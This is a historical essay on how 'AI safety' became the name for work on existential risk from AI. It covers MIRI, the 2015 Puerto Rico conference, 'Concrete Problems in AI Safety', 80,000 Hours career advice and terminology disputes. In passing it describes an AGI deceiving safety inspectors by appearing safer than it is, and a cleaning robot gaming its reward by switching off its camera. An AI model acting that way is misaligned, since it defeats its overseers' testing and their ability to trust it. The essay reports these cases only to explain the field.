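# "AI safety" as a name for work on existential risk from AI, and the community that took it up

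## How the phrase came into use, 2000 to 2016

People use "AI safety" in two senses. In the broad sense, it means work on preventing any harm from any artificial intelligence (AI) system, such as a bank's loan model that rejects applicants because of their race or a self-driving car that fails to brake. In the narrow sense, it means work on preventing existential or other catastrophic harm from advanced AI. An existential risk, or x-risk, is a risk of human extinction or of an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects.

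Engineers had their own meaning for "safety" long before this. In safety science, the discipline behind industrial standards for cars and electronic equipment, a safe system is one that poses no unacceptable risk of harm to human health, property or the environment, and the harms are mostly direct and physical. *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) takes that meaning as its baseline. It argues that the word has since stretched to cover systemic injustice and existential risk, and that there is no clear consensus on what makes an AI system safe. Existential risk arguably fits the older meaning too, since extinction is harm to human health.

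Two communities gave the phrase its narrow sense. The rationalist community formed around the website LessWrong, whose members discuss how to reason better and worried about AI from the start. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*, the site grew out of posts by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, a blog the economist Robin Hanson began in 2006. Effective altruism, or EA, is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good, including through their choice of career. The movement's ties to work on AI risk grew stronger in 2013, according to the same timeline.

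A related term, "AI alignment", means getting AI systems to pursue the aims their designers or users intend, though some writers use it for all of AI safety in the narrow sense. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) calls the narrow sense "AI existential safety", a later name that removes the ambiguity.

### "Friendly AI" and "AI risk"

In the 2000s the community mostly used names other than "AI safety" for its subject. In July 2000 Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its official mission until 2006 was to create "a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence". By 25 October 2000 Yudkowsky (2000) was posting in a transhumanist mailing list thread with "friendly AI" in its subject line. The next year, *Creating Friendly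 AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) set out the design at length. *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), a short introduction from the same spring, defines it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, good for humans and humanity.

This was the name of a product, a good machine that the institute hoped to build. Burden and colleagues observe that the institute later moved from trying to bring about advanced AI to working on its dangers, though they cannot date the change. That shift probably made the old name a worse fit, and other names were already in use. The institute's bulletin for May 2004, *The SIAI Voice*, which Emerson (2004) sent to a mailing list, carried the motto "A nonprofit and community for humane AI research". In June 2006 Yudkowsky (2006) circulated a draft chapter on AI and existential risk with the file name AIRisk.pdf, and a critic answered it with a page titled *Reply to AIRisk* (2006).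 The term "AI risk" lasted, but it names the danger rather than the people working against it.

"Friendly AI" was still in use in 2011. In a conversation recorded that year by the charity evaluator GiveWell (2011), GiveWell's co-founder Holden Karnofsky asked whether the institute's output would help ensure that AI is "friendly". Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, replied that the institute's greatest contribution was to have pointed out "the problem of Friendly AI" at all. Yudkowsky had coined the term. According to the Alignment Forum's *friendly artificial intelligence* entry, readers associated it with his own proposals for how such a machine should behave, and "AI alignment" replaced it in research from around 2015.

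### Who said "AI safety" first

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy "literally coined the term", according to *Heading off catastrophe* (2025), a profile from the University of Louisville, Yampolskiy's employer. The claim rests on Yampolskiy (2013), *Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering*, a paper presented at a conference in 2011 and published in a Springer volume two years later. The title contains the words "Artificial Intelligence Safety", but the abstract shows that "safety" belongs with "engineering". Yampolskiy proposes "a new science of safety engineering for intelligent artificial agents", which would apply an existing discipline to AI. Yampolskiy was arguing against machine ethics, the attempt to have machines make moral decisions, and wanted engineers to demand proof that a system would stay safe even while it rewrote itself.

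A companion paper, Yampolskiy and Fox's *Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence*, announces "a new field which we will term 'AI Safety Engineering'". Its next paragraph describes a "common theme in AI safety research", the idea of locking a superintelligent machine inside sealed hardware, and traces it to Eric Drexler in 1986. This reference to existing research implies that Yampolskiy and Fox did not think they had just invented the phrase "AI safety".

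The phrase appeared on mailing lists eight years before Yampolskiy's conference paper. On 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard's *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI* (2003) attacked the Singularity Institute for ignoring politics. Hibbard argued that corporations would build machines to value profit and governments would build them to value power, so only regulation under democratic control could protect everyone else. The critique used the phrase "safe AI". Yudkowsky answered, and two days later Hibbard (2003) replied on SL4, a mailing list for discussion of the singularity, and on a second list for AI researchers. The reply used "AI safety" three times. "I never claimed that AI safety is a sure thing," Hibbard wrote, and compared the regulation of AI with that of nuclear power. The argument was about superintelligent machines throughout, so Hibbard, an opponent of the institute, was using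 the phrase in its narrow sense.

The institute itself was using the phrase by about 2010. In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues (2010) list among their assets "seed research about catastrophic AI risks and AI safety technologies". The surviving copy was typeset again later and cites a web page accessed in May 2012, so its wording is weaker evidence for 2010 than Hibbard's email is for 2003. Either way, the university's claim is wrong. Yampolskiy gave "AI safety engineering" its name and was early in promoting the subject to academic computer scientists. "AI safety" combines two common words and probably has no single inventor.

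### MIRI's argument of August 2014

Between 2003 and 2014, "AI safety" was one of several names for work on existential risk from AI. An argument that the phrase's narrow and broad senses describe the same subject at different scales widened its use. MIRI made this argument on its blog in August 2014, in a post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that could pursue its goals across a very wide range of situations.

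MIRI's reasoning starts from ordinary software. Engineers already struggle to verify AI programs because a complex program can enter more states than anyone can test. Autonomy makes this harder. A Mars rover that nobody can pilot directly from Earth, for example, has to make irreversible decisions and almost never fail. Generality adds to the difficulty because the owners of a general system will want to use it in more and more settings, so nobody can list in advance all the conditions under which it must behave well, or build a test environment that contains them. MIRI therefore describes AGI as "an extreme manifestation of many ordinary AI safety challenges".

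People who cite the argument tend to leave out the qualification that follows it in the post. A general system succeeds by modelling its surroundings, including its programmers, so it might work out that passing the safety inspection would serve its goals, and choose actions that make it look safer than it is. Boilers and rovers do not do this, and ordinary testing assumes that the thing being tested is not trying to pass. For that reason the post calls AGI "a fundamentally new kind of safety challenge". Its terms reflect this difference, with "AI safety" mostly meaning the whole engineering subject and "AGI safety" meaning the research that MIRI wanted to see.

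A month later Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, interviewed John Fox, a scientist who studied safety in applications such as medicine rather than existential risk. MIRI's *John Fox on AI safety* (2014) opens with a question about Fox's many years of "studying AI safety issues, in particular in medical contexts". Fox had worked on medical AI since the 1970s and had co-written a book in 2000 on AI in hazardous applications. Fox worried about programs with errors, medical knowledge bases that prescribe the wrong treatment, and doctors who lose their skills. In the early 1990s Fox had led a project on designing trustworthy AI for safety-critical work, but found that commercial suppliers put safety last.

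Fox nonetheless saw the link that MIRI saw. As medical systems gained autonomy, Fox said, the challenges they raised were "beginning to mirror those raised by the singularity hypothesis". Fox thought standard hazard studies would probably be enough for household robots and "nursebots", but saw no convincing reason to think existing techniques could guarantee the safety of an AGI. So at least one engineer who did not already fear extinction had come to believe in the continuity by thinking about medical systems.

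### Puerto Rico, January 2015

The next step was to win over the people who built AI. From 2 to 5 January 2015, the Future of Life Institute, a young nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, held a closed conference in San Juan called "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". The guests included the three founders of DeepMind, Elon Musk, Yudkowsky, and Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Peter Norvig. The programme did not use the word "safety". Its sessions covered both near-term and distant questions. One was about the law of self-driving cars, including who would bring lawsuits, and against whom, if the cars halved American road deaths. Another was about whether "friendly AI" was possible and whether an intelligence explosion, in which machines rapidly improve themselves beyond human level, was science or fiction.

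The open letter that followed, which came with a separate list of research priorities, does not use the phrase either. The signatories recommended research to make increasingly capable AI systems "robust and beneficial", and added that "our AI systems must do what we want them to do". They mentioned the end of disease and poverty as possible benefits and spoke of avoiding "potential pitfalls", but they did not name any pitfalls or mention extinction.

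The organisers' choice of words looks deliberate, because their friends were using "AI safety" that same week. Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), which had helped to support the conference, reproduced the letter on 11 January with its own introduction. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reports that over 70 "AI scientists and AI safety researchers" had signed. It lists Russell and Norvig among the AI scientists. The AI safety researchers it names are Yudkowsky, Muehlhauser and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* had come out the year before. None of the three was known for work on the safety of cars or medical software. CSER was already using "AI safety researcher" to mean someone who worked on the risk from superintelligence, and it distinguished these researchers from AI scientists.

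A page dated 12 October 2015 on the Future of Life Institute's website is headed *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico*. Below the heading are the meeting's original title and a programme in which two of the four themes went to economists and lawyers. The heading may be only a web editor's shorthand, but someone at the institute thought "AI safety" was now the natural description of a meeting that had discussed traffic law, wages and the intelligence explosion.

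### "Concrete Problems in AI Safety"

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and three colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which did more than any earlier text to make the phrase respectable in machine learning. *Concrete Problems* is about accidents, which it defines as unintended and harmful behaviour that may emerge from the poor design of real-world AI systems. This definition excludes deliberate misuse, and the paper treats fairness and privacy as related topics with their own literatures. The definition sets no threshold of severity, so it covers anything from a broken vase to a catastrophe.

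The authors explain their five problems with one example, an imaginary robot that cleans an office:

- **Negative side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because the straight path is faster and nobody told it to care about vases.
- **Reward hacking.** If its designers reward it for seeing no mess, it can earn the reward by switching off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** It should throw away sweet wrappers and keep lost phones, but it cannot ask a person about every object on the floor.
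- **Safe exploration.** It may try out new ways of mopping, but should never try putting a wet mop in a power socket.
- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in one kind of building may be dangerous in another.

A machine learning researcher could start on any of these problems the same week, with existing methods and measurable results, and without an opinion about superintelligence. This was deliberate. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" acknowledged that much of the debate about AI accidents had centered on extreme scenarios, but said that accidents could be discussed productively without them and that invoking them invites speculation. It also said that work on practical problems should help against both short-term and long-term risks. The reward-hacking robot resembles MIRI's inspection-passing AGI in that both satisfy a test while defeating its purpose. The paper had roots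 in the older circle, as Steinhardt and a fourth author, Paul Christiano, are both in the group photograph from Puerto Rico.

### Krueger's account of the motive

David Krueger, an AI researcher who was a founding research director of the UK government's AI Security Institute, writes in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* (2026) that the community adopted "AI safety" around 2015 "in what I view as an effort to legitimize" its work on existential risk, by widening the term to include things like keeping self-driving cars from crashing. Krueger cites *Concrete Problems* as the example. By Krueger's account, the effort partly worked, in that Yarin Gal, Krueger's fellow research director at the institute, was happy to be an AI safety researcher but not an "existential safety" one.

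Some of the record fits this account well. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016) explains that it set superintelligence aside partly because such talk put critics off. The October 2015 heading put road law and the intelligence explosion under one label. Krueger was also an early member of the community, which gives Krueger's account of its motives some weight.

The dates fit Krueger's theory poorly. Hibbard used the phrase in 2003 and the Singularity Institute was using it by about 2010, both in the narrow sense, so the community did not need to find it in 2015. The open letter of January 2015 was written for AI researchers to sign, so a respectable term that reassured them would have been most useful there, but the letter does not use the phrase. Krueger's claim can therefore explain at most how a term already in use came to be used more broadly, mainly from late 2015 on.

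The belief that near-term and long-term AI problems are continuous also predates the supposed tactic. *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, a chapter by Bostrom and Yudkowsky that Yampolskiy and Fox cited before its publication, begins with ethical issues in the near future of AI, opening with a bank whose mortgage algorithm discriminates by race, and moves on to the safety of machines that approach human intelligence. MIRI's 2014 post is even harder to read as packaging, because after "extreme manifestation" it goes on to argue at length that ordinary engineering would not be enough, which an author who only wanted to borrow the standing of ordinary engineering would have left out.

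None of this rules out Krueger's account, because Amodei and colleagues may well have believed that the two problems were continuous and also noticed that saying so made others more receptive. No known minutes or letters record anyone deciding on the name, and Krueger's phrase "in what I view as" shows that the account is a participant's interpretation.

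## Careers, funding and the "AI safety researcher", 2015 to 2023

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" gave researchers problems to work on, but a mathematics student who wanted to work on them still needed advice on how to get a job. Much of that advice came from 80,000 Hours, a charity in the effective altruism movement. Because it wrote for newcomers, it had to explain what the field was for and what to call it, so its career pages can be used to trace when and how "AI safety" became a profession.

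### From "AI risk research" to "AI safety"

In December 2015 the charity 80,000 Hours called the field "AI risk research". Its *How to pursue a career in research to lower the risks* gives the goal as lowering "the risk that superintelligent machines do harmful things not intended by their creators". The charity had interviewed academics, managers at AI companies and the head of MIRI. It told readers they could work in universities, companies or nonprofits, and that the field had room for economists, philosophers and historians. For technical work it wanted people who could do well in a top-20 graduate programme in computer science or mathematics. It also warned that the work carried a professional risk, because the wider academic community did not yet respect the subject.

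By August 2016 the name had changed. That month the charity published *AI safety syllabus*, a guide for undergraduates by the machine learning researcher Jan Leike. Leike advised them to take a PhD in machine learning or a related subject, become good at it, and turn to safety in the last year or two. This would have reduced the professional risk, because students would have ordinary credentials before taking up an unusual subject. Leike recommended four texts for finding problems to work on, including "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", published two months earlier, which sets superintelligence aside, and a MIRI paper about aligning superintelligence with human interests.

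David Krueger, who later argued that the community adopted "AI safety" to make its work look legitimate, contributed to this syllabus. The timing fits his account better than the earlier evidence does, since the charity switched to "AI safety" just after researchers at Google and OpenAI had made the term respectable. But the charity gave no reason for the switch, and Leike may have picked up the word from the paper's title. Usage was unsettled anyway, since CSER had already written of "AI safety researchers" in January 2015.

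The charity 80,000 Hours has ranked risks from AI as its top problem since 2016, according to its *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* (2025). Robert Wiblin explained why in a 2017 profile of the problem, using the example of an imaginary drug company that gives its algorithms the goal of reducing the incidence of cancer. The algorithms design a compound that prevents cancer, everyone takes it, and years later it kills them all, which meets the goal because people who die young do not get cancer. Wiblin put the chance of a serious catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century at between 1 and 10 per cent. He suggested that readers could do technical research on keeping a machine's goals in line with human intentions, study how governments should respond, or help indirectly by publicising the problem.

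80,000 Hours still used several names for the work after 2016. In 2018 it published an interview with Leike on becoming a "machine learning alignment researcher" and a guide to working on "AI safety & robustness" by Catherine Olsson, an engineer at Google Brain. It now files both under "AI safety technical research". Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of the charity, reviewed that career in October 2021, and an entry on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site, gives its rating as a "priority path". The usual route still began with a PhD in machine learning, followed by a post at a leading safety centre and, eventually, directing research there.

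Benjamin Hilton stated the goal most plainly in the title of the next profile, *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* (2022). He guessed that the risk of an existential catastrophe from AI within 100 years was around 10 per cent. He recommended technical, strategy and policy research, and supporting work such as operations, journalism and donating from a high salary.

In its 2023 review of "AI safety technical research", 80,000 Hours told readers that the career "may just be the highest-impact thing you can do". It advised them to learn Python, study calculus and linear algebra, become good software engineers, and take a PhD if they wanted to lead research. The purpose of the work was still to prevent an existential catastrophe, but the career prospects had improved a great deal since 2015. There were now safety teams at DeepMind and OpenAI and research groups at MIT, Oxford, Cambridge, Carnegie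 Mellon and Berkeley. Many of the jobs paid wages competitive with the technology industry around San Francisco, where the median software engineer earned $222,000 in 2020.

### Who was in the estimate of 300 people

In August 2022 Hilton estimated that around 300 people worldwide were working directly on existential risk from AI, about two-thirds of them in technical research and the rest in strategy, policy and advocacy. Hilton went through AI Watch, a database of organisations and their staff, and guessed what proportion of each organisation's staff worked on existential risk. The 90 per cent confidence interval ran from about 100 to about 1,500.

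A commenter asked why there were still only 300 people after the cause had spent most of a decade at the top of the movement's agenda. Hilton replied, "I'm only counting people working directly on AI safety," and later in the same reply explained that the count covers "AI existential safety rather than broader AI ethics or AI safety issues". Hilton thus used "AI safety" first in the narrow sense and then in the broad one.

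Hilton (2023) sets out the rules more fully in *How many people are working (directly) on reducing existential risk from AI*. They exclude students on AI safety courses, who are still training, and researchers who study racial bias in loan software. They also exclude engineers who build a model that safety researchers might use, if the model has some other main purpose, and people trying to prevent war between great powers, although success might lower the risk from AI indirectly. Hilton did not count the time spent writing the profile. He separately estimated that about 800 people worked in supporting roles, but this was little more than a guess, with an interval from 2 to 2,357.

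These rules can count one researcher and exclude another who does the same work. Suppose two researchers use the same interpretability method to find out which internal features of a neural network produce its answers. One works at a nonprofit and wants to catch future AI systems that hide their intentions. The other works at a university hospital and wants to know whether a program that reads X-rays relies on the lungs or on a label in the corner of the film. Hilton would count the first and probably not the second, because only the first is working to reduce existential risk.

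80,000 Hours acknowledged in its 2023 review that much relevant work, particularly in academia, is not labelled "safety" and does not mention existential risk, and gave interpretability as an example. Counting researchers by aim is still useful for estimating how many people choose their projects to reduce existential risk. A nonprofit researcher who studies interpretability for that reason would presumably drop it if it turned out not to help, while a hospital researcher who studies it for other reasons would not. But counting by aim is a poor way to measure how much useful research exists.

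Research intended to make AI safer may not do so. A commenter on the 2022 profile, posting as Sjlver, argued that interpretability research makes companies more confident in their models, so they release more of them sooner, and that companies would probably pay for this research anyway. Hilton replied that the overall effect still seemed likely to be positive.

The figure of 300 has also caused confusion because it refers to two different groups. In December 2022 Hilton raised the estimate for the whole field to 400, after averaging three estimates made in different ways:

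| Basis of the estimate | Technical | Governance and strategy |
|---|---|---|
| AI Watch database | 196 | 151 |
| Gavin Leech's earlier estimate, with a share of academic work | 580 | 100 |
| Stephen McAleese's earlier estimate | 267 | 81 |

Hilton took the geometric mean of the three numbers, which gives about 312 technical researchers and 107 others, or roughly 400 people in all. Hilton described the change as a better estimate rather than growth in the field. The "around 300 people" that 80,000 Hours cited in 2023 covered only technical researchers, whereas the August 2022 figure of 300 had included everyone. The highest technical figure in the table comes from the method that most explicitly allowed for academic work, so the total depends heavily on how one counts people outside the dedicated organisations.

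### Money and the ways in

The field had little money at first. GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) puts the annual budgets of MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute at about $1 million each, and mentions $10 million that Elon Musk had given the Future of Life Institute to pass on to researchers. Wiblin estimated that total spending was $3 million in 2015 and $9 million in 2017. Hilton estimated that around $50 million was spent on reducing the worst risks from AI in 2020.

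One of the largest donors was Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky and now called Coefficient Giving. It funded research and also field-building, the effort to bring more people into a field through advice, courses, events and grants. The foundation calls this "capacity building", and Asya Bergal, who makes such grants, describes the programme in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work*. The capacity-building team has 11 staff and gave away over $150 million in 2025, about 50 times what Wiblin thought the whole field had spent ten years earlier.

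Many people entered the field through a student group and then a reading course. *AGI safety fundamentals curriculum and application* describes one such course, which had eight weeks of readings and a final project. Participants met weekly for an hour and a half in groups of four to six, with a facilitator. After the course, they might apply for a fellowship such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers, or for a grant to study or work independently.

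Bergal collected several people's accounts of how they entered the field. The founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, was given Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in the first week of university in 2015. The founder later did a machine learning PhD to prepare for safety work, received a grant in 2022 and got a place at MATS in early 2023. A physics student in Queensland, who helped run an effective altruism group, moved from climate activism to modelling nuclear winter and then to AI. The student was turned down by two research institutes but accepted into the MATS pilot. After sending an organiser a document on how to improve the programme, the student was offered a job there and has been one of its leaders since late 2022.

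Bergal chose people who seemed to be doing important work, so these accounts do not show how often the route succeeds. The funder's 2023 survey offers broader evidence. It asked people who were working on global catastrophic risks, or were likely to, what had most influenced their careers, and each could list four things without prompting. The 329 respondents included employees of AI companies, staff at research and policy organisations, and people early in their careers. The table gives the four most common answers, followed by the figures for two of the community's websites:

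| Influence | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| A university group | 25% |
| 80,000 Hours | 20% |
| Effective altruism conferences | 12% |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky's writing | 11% |
| LessWrong | 4% |
| EA Forum | 3% |

In all, 60 per cent of respondents named at least one programme or organisation that the team was funding. Bergal takes this as evidence that deliberate efforts to change people's careers work, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. As *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* acknowledges, the funder found respondents in an ad hoc way, partly through the organisations whose influence it was trying to measure. It also ran the survey itself, which may have made respondents more likely to think of its grantees, and it was the largest funder of 80,000 Hours. The survey also missed people who had joined a student group but gone into unrelated careers.

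The survey is better evidence of where the community thinks its members came from. The published list of 27 influences includes two research institutes at Oxford but no computer science departments. A survey that recruited through machine learning conferences might have produced a very different list.

### The charge of insularity

Shazeda Ahmed and colleagues (2024) examined this network critically in *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*. An epistemic culture is the set of practices a group uses to arrive at what it regards as knowledge. Ahmed and colleagues analysed the community's web forums, career advice, AI forecasts, safety research and prize competitions. They concluded that people interested in effective altruism, existential risk and longtermism (a concern for the very long-run future) had merged into one "AI safety epistemic community", whose recruitment and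 production of knowledge reinforced each other. Members had spread into technology companies, universities and policy organisations, which gave their ideas influence well beyond the forums. The researchers argue that anyone who wants to evaluate the community's claims has to understand how it fuses them with moral convictions.

The charge of insularity is based on this reliance on one funder. A student might learn about the risk from a group funded by Open Philanthropy, get advice from a charity it also funded, and then apply to it for a grant. If the people at each stage share a mistaken assumption, the student may never meet anyone with a reason to question it. However, the study can give the charge only limited support, because it analyzed the community's own forums and competitions. These can show how ideas circulate inside the community, but are less able to show how often members take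 up ideas from elsewhere.

The community's reply is that outsiders had neglected the problem. In the 2022 exchange about the figure of 300, Hilton argued that AI safety had been so neglected outside effective altruism that anyone who started an organisation was likely to belong to the movement. Observers then saw the result as an effective altruist organisation. The charity's warning of December 2015 supports this, since a field that academics do not respect will recruit from outside academia. Even in 2023, 80,000 Hours thought there were probably no university courses in the subject.

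This reply explains how the field came to depend on one movement, but does not answer the worry that the dependence affects the field's judgement. It is also partly circular, because Hilton's count left out most academics who did relevant work for other reasons, and so was bound to show a field made up largely of people who shared the movement's concern. Hilton conceded much of this, saying that the focus on existential risk made the count more likely to pick out a subset of effective altruists.

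### Growth since 2023

The field is now several times larger, though nobody has a good figure. McAleese (2025), in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, estimated that the equivalent of 1,100 people worked on AI safety full time, about 600 of them in technical research and 500 in areas such as policy and advocacy. McAleese had estimated 400 for 2022. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* overstates the growth by comparing the 1,100 with the charity's old estimate of 300, which Hilton had already replaced with 400.

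A commenter who works on technical safety in academia objected that McAleese had counted people at AI safety organisations and missed researchers who do not use the label. McAleese agreed. The list also overcounts. It includes Apart Research twice, and it counts 15 people each at the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which are better known for work on accountability and the present effects of AI. Hilton's rules would have excluded most of the people at these two institutes. 80,000 Hours thinks the real number working on major AI risks is "a few thousand", an estimate Qureshi (2026) repeats in *How AI could create the world’s biggest problems*.

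In April 2025 the charity 80,000 Hours decided to focus mainly on helping people work on the arrival of AGI, which it thought plausible by 2030. It kept its older articles online but planned little or no new research on careers unrelated to AI. One commenter asked it to launch the AI work under a separate name, arguing that newer projects could not quickly replace a careers service that covered many causes. 80,000 Hours (2025) replied that its website did not reflect how urgent it thought the problem was.

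The charity has since broadened its view of the problem. Its main AI profile had mostly concerned machines whose goals conflict with those of humans. 80,000 Hours' *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* adds the danger that a small group could use AI to seize power, even if the machines do exactly what that group wants. 80,000 Hours now chooses what to cover by how much the work would help AI go better, rather than by how closely it relates to AI. Research on preventing pandemics can therefore qualify if AI makes pandemics more likely.

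## Objections to the name from within the community, to 2023

While 80,000 Hours was recruiting people into "AI safety", some people already in the field were arguing that the name was wrong. They objected that the community worried about extinction, while "safety" covers any harm, however minor. A student, funder or company can therefore adopt the term without sharing that worry, and others may not notice.

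The name confused some newcomers. Scott Aaronson, an expert on quantum computing, took a year's leave from the University of Texas to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In a talk in November 2022, he admitted that only months earlier he had thought "AI ethics" and "AI safety" meant more or less the same thing. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, recounts the talk, including Aaronson's discovery that the two communities "despise each other".

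Confusion alone does little damage, though. A carmaker that calls its work on brakes AI safety does not hinder anyone who studies superintelligence. The critics had to explain what would go wrong, and their fears differed.

Some feared that the name would lead to wasted effort. In a 2017 discussion on the EA Forum, one commenter recalled that chemists had relabelled their work as nanotechnology when that word attracted money, and predicted that computer science departments would do the same with AI safety. A later worry was that sincere researchers who found the extinction problem too hard might switch to the problem of sexist chatbots, where there is something obvious to do, and still call their work safety.

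Others feared "safety-washing", in which a company uses the word "safety" to appear to address dangers it is ignoring. But the charge can be unfair. One EA Forum member described a researcher who has read the arguments for existential risk, finds them flimsy, and so works on nearer dangers such as faulty medical diagnosis. That researcher is "literally working on making AI safer" but could still be accused of safety-washing. The member, who shared the researcher's view of existential risk, thought the phrase "existential safety" would clear up a lot of the confusion.

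Another objection was that the name was not candid. Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley, said in a 2020 podcast that people who cared about extinction had used "AI safety" as a "euphemism", which would mean that outsiders who agreed to support AI safety had not been told it was about extinction. *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) quotes his remarks at length.

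The last two fears apply to different audiences. Safety-washing deceives people who understand "safety" to be about catastrophe, such as a graduate choosing an employer on 80,000 Hours' advice. Those who call the name a euphemism assume that most people do not understand it that way.

### "AI accidents", 2017

The 2017 discussion began when a contributor to the EA Forum asked members to talk less about "AI risk" and more about "AI accidents", using the definition of an accident from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety". The contributor thought that "AI risk" made people picture a murderous superintelligence, so sceptics who did worry about smaller failures felt obliged to say that AI risk was the wrong thing to worry about.

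The word "accident" covers harms of every size. The contributor's examples ranged from a self-driving car crash, racist software in the courts, and a housekeeping robot that is told to cook something for dinner and cooks the cat, up to a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal. Sceptics and believers would then disagree only about how large an accident to worry about. The word also made clear that the machine need not be malicious. And it might help inside governments, where officials may be ridiculed for bringing up extinction, because any discussion of accidents would include the large ones unless somebody ruled them out.

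One critic objected that "accidents" made the problem sound too narrowly technical, like bugs that better programming could fix. The contributor pointed out that "poor design" in the definition covers more than bugs. The critic replied that an accident is a departure from how a system normally behaves, whereas the community feared an advanced system that does exactly what its designers specified, with terrible results. The contributor was right about the definition, but the proposal was about how ordinary listeners would understand the word, and they would probably understand it as the critic did. Another commenter warned that people would use the mild idea of preventing accidents to win agreement and then pursue the much more specific concerns of Bostrom and MIRI. The commenter thought this would spare members some embarrassment but confuse two different things.

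Participants in the thread also disagreed about whether "AI safety" should include "AGI safety". One commenter wanted to keep the terms separate, because work on AI safety might do little for AGI safety. The commenter said that a student who signs up for a class on AI safety needs to know whether to expect "Robot mishaps or the alignment problem?" The contributor replied that AI safety has to include AGI safety, since otherwise people end up saying that AI safety may not help with AGI safety. The contributor also argued that work on AGI safety was unpopular, so it was more likely to get funding as part of a larger category than on its own. Krueger later ascribed a similar motive to the whole community, although one member's argument in 2017 doesn't establish why others had adopted the term earlier.

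### "Existential safety", 2020

In *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, Critch and Krueger (2020) used "existential safety" for the narrow sense, preventing human extinction, and left "safety" with its everyday meaning. They wrote that the AI systems of 2020 were too limited to threaten humanity's existence. Methods that stop an autonomous vehicle from killing people might carry over to more powerful systems, or might give engineers a false sense of security and then fail on those systems. Fairness and accountability, which were not usually considered safety problems, could become matters of survival once AI had enough influence over the world.

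In the podcast, Critch was not sure that the euphemism had been a mistake. He said it was hard to talk about negative outcomes from AI before 2018, and "Concrete Problems" had helped make the subject normal. But by 2020 he thought using the euphemism was doing harm. He had often heard colleagues say that self-driving car navigation was "not really AI safety", which makes no sense to anyone who knows only the ordinary meaning of the words.

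That November Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, scored ten research areas for how much they helped with existential safety:

| Research area | Helpfulness to existential safety |
|---|---|
| Accountability in machine learning | 8/10 |
| Interpretability | 8/10 |
| Computational social choice (methods for collective decisions) | 7/10 |
| Fairness in machine learning | 6/10 |
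| Human-robot interaction | 6/10 |
| Side-effect minimisation | 4/10 |
| Agent foundations (the theory of agents and their decisions) | 3/10 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning (training several AI agents to interact) | 2/10 |
| Preference learning | 1/10 |
| Robustness to unfamiliar conditions | 1/10 |

Critch called the scores entirely subjective, and few of his colleagues would have produced the same list. But the list shows that work with a narrower aim can still cover as wide a range of topics. Critch ranked both fairness and accountability, which belong to AI ethics, above side effects and distributional shift, two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems".

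ARCHES restricted the new term to extinction, partly because people can agree on what extinction is. Five months later, Critch extended it to any outcome at least as morally bad as extinction, which he described as "a bit more general".

When Richard Ngo was preparing a series of essays on existential risk from AI, a reader who had seen ARCHES suggested putting "existential safety" or "extinction risk" in the title. Ngo agreed that "AI safety" was too broad but thought "extinction" would sound too weird, since even people in the field seldom used the word. He preferred "AGI safety" because he thought the effects of AGI would be so large that existential safety was the default concern. When he asked who talked about medium-sized risks from AGI, another reader replied that he had done so himself, in a chapter on catastrophes that kill 10 million people or more.

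One institution, the Future of Life Institute, did adopt the term "existential safety". Its *AI Existential Safety Research Definition* (2023) covers research into the most probable ways that AI could cause an existential catastrophe, as well as arguments that the field's existing lists of technical problems are misguided.

### Safe but useless, 2022

In October 2022, *What does it mean for an AGI to be 'safe'?* raised a different objection. A researcher whose goal is safety might build an AGI that does nothing, and so harms nobody, and claim success. The post sets a very low bar for "safe", a chance of no more than 50 per cent that deploying the system kills more than a billion people. But the system must also be capable enough to end the period in which somebody else's AGI could destroy the world, and it is hard to build a system that meets both conditions.

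Some in the community objected that "safety" is too modest a goal, since the larger goal is for AI to make the long-run future go well. Yudkowsky had made a similar point years earlier, observing that engineers have no separate theory of "bridge safety" because staying up is part of what it means to build a bridge.

The bridge comparison can also support the other side, since engineers talk about safe bridges and nobody concludes that the best bridge is one closed to traffic. The main dispute in the comments was over the second condition. One participant saw safety as an ongoing process, with no single decisive use of AI, and a defender of the post asked for a realistic description of how that would go. They disagreed about how the danger would end, and a different word would not have settled that.

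### Why "alignment" did not settle the matter

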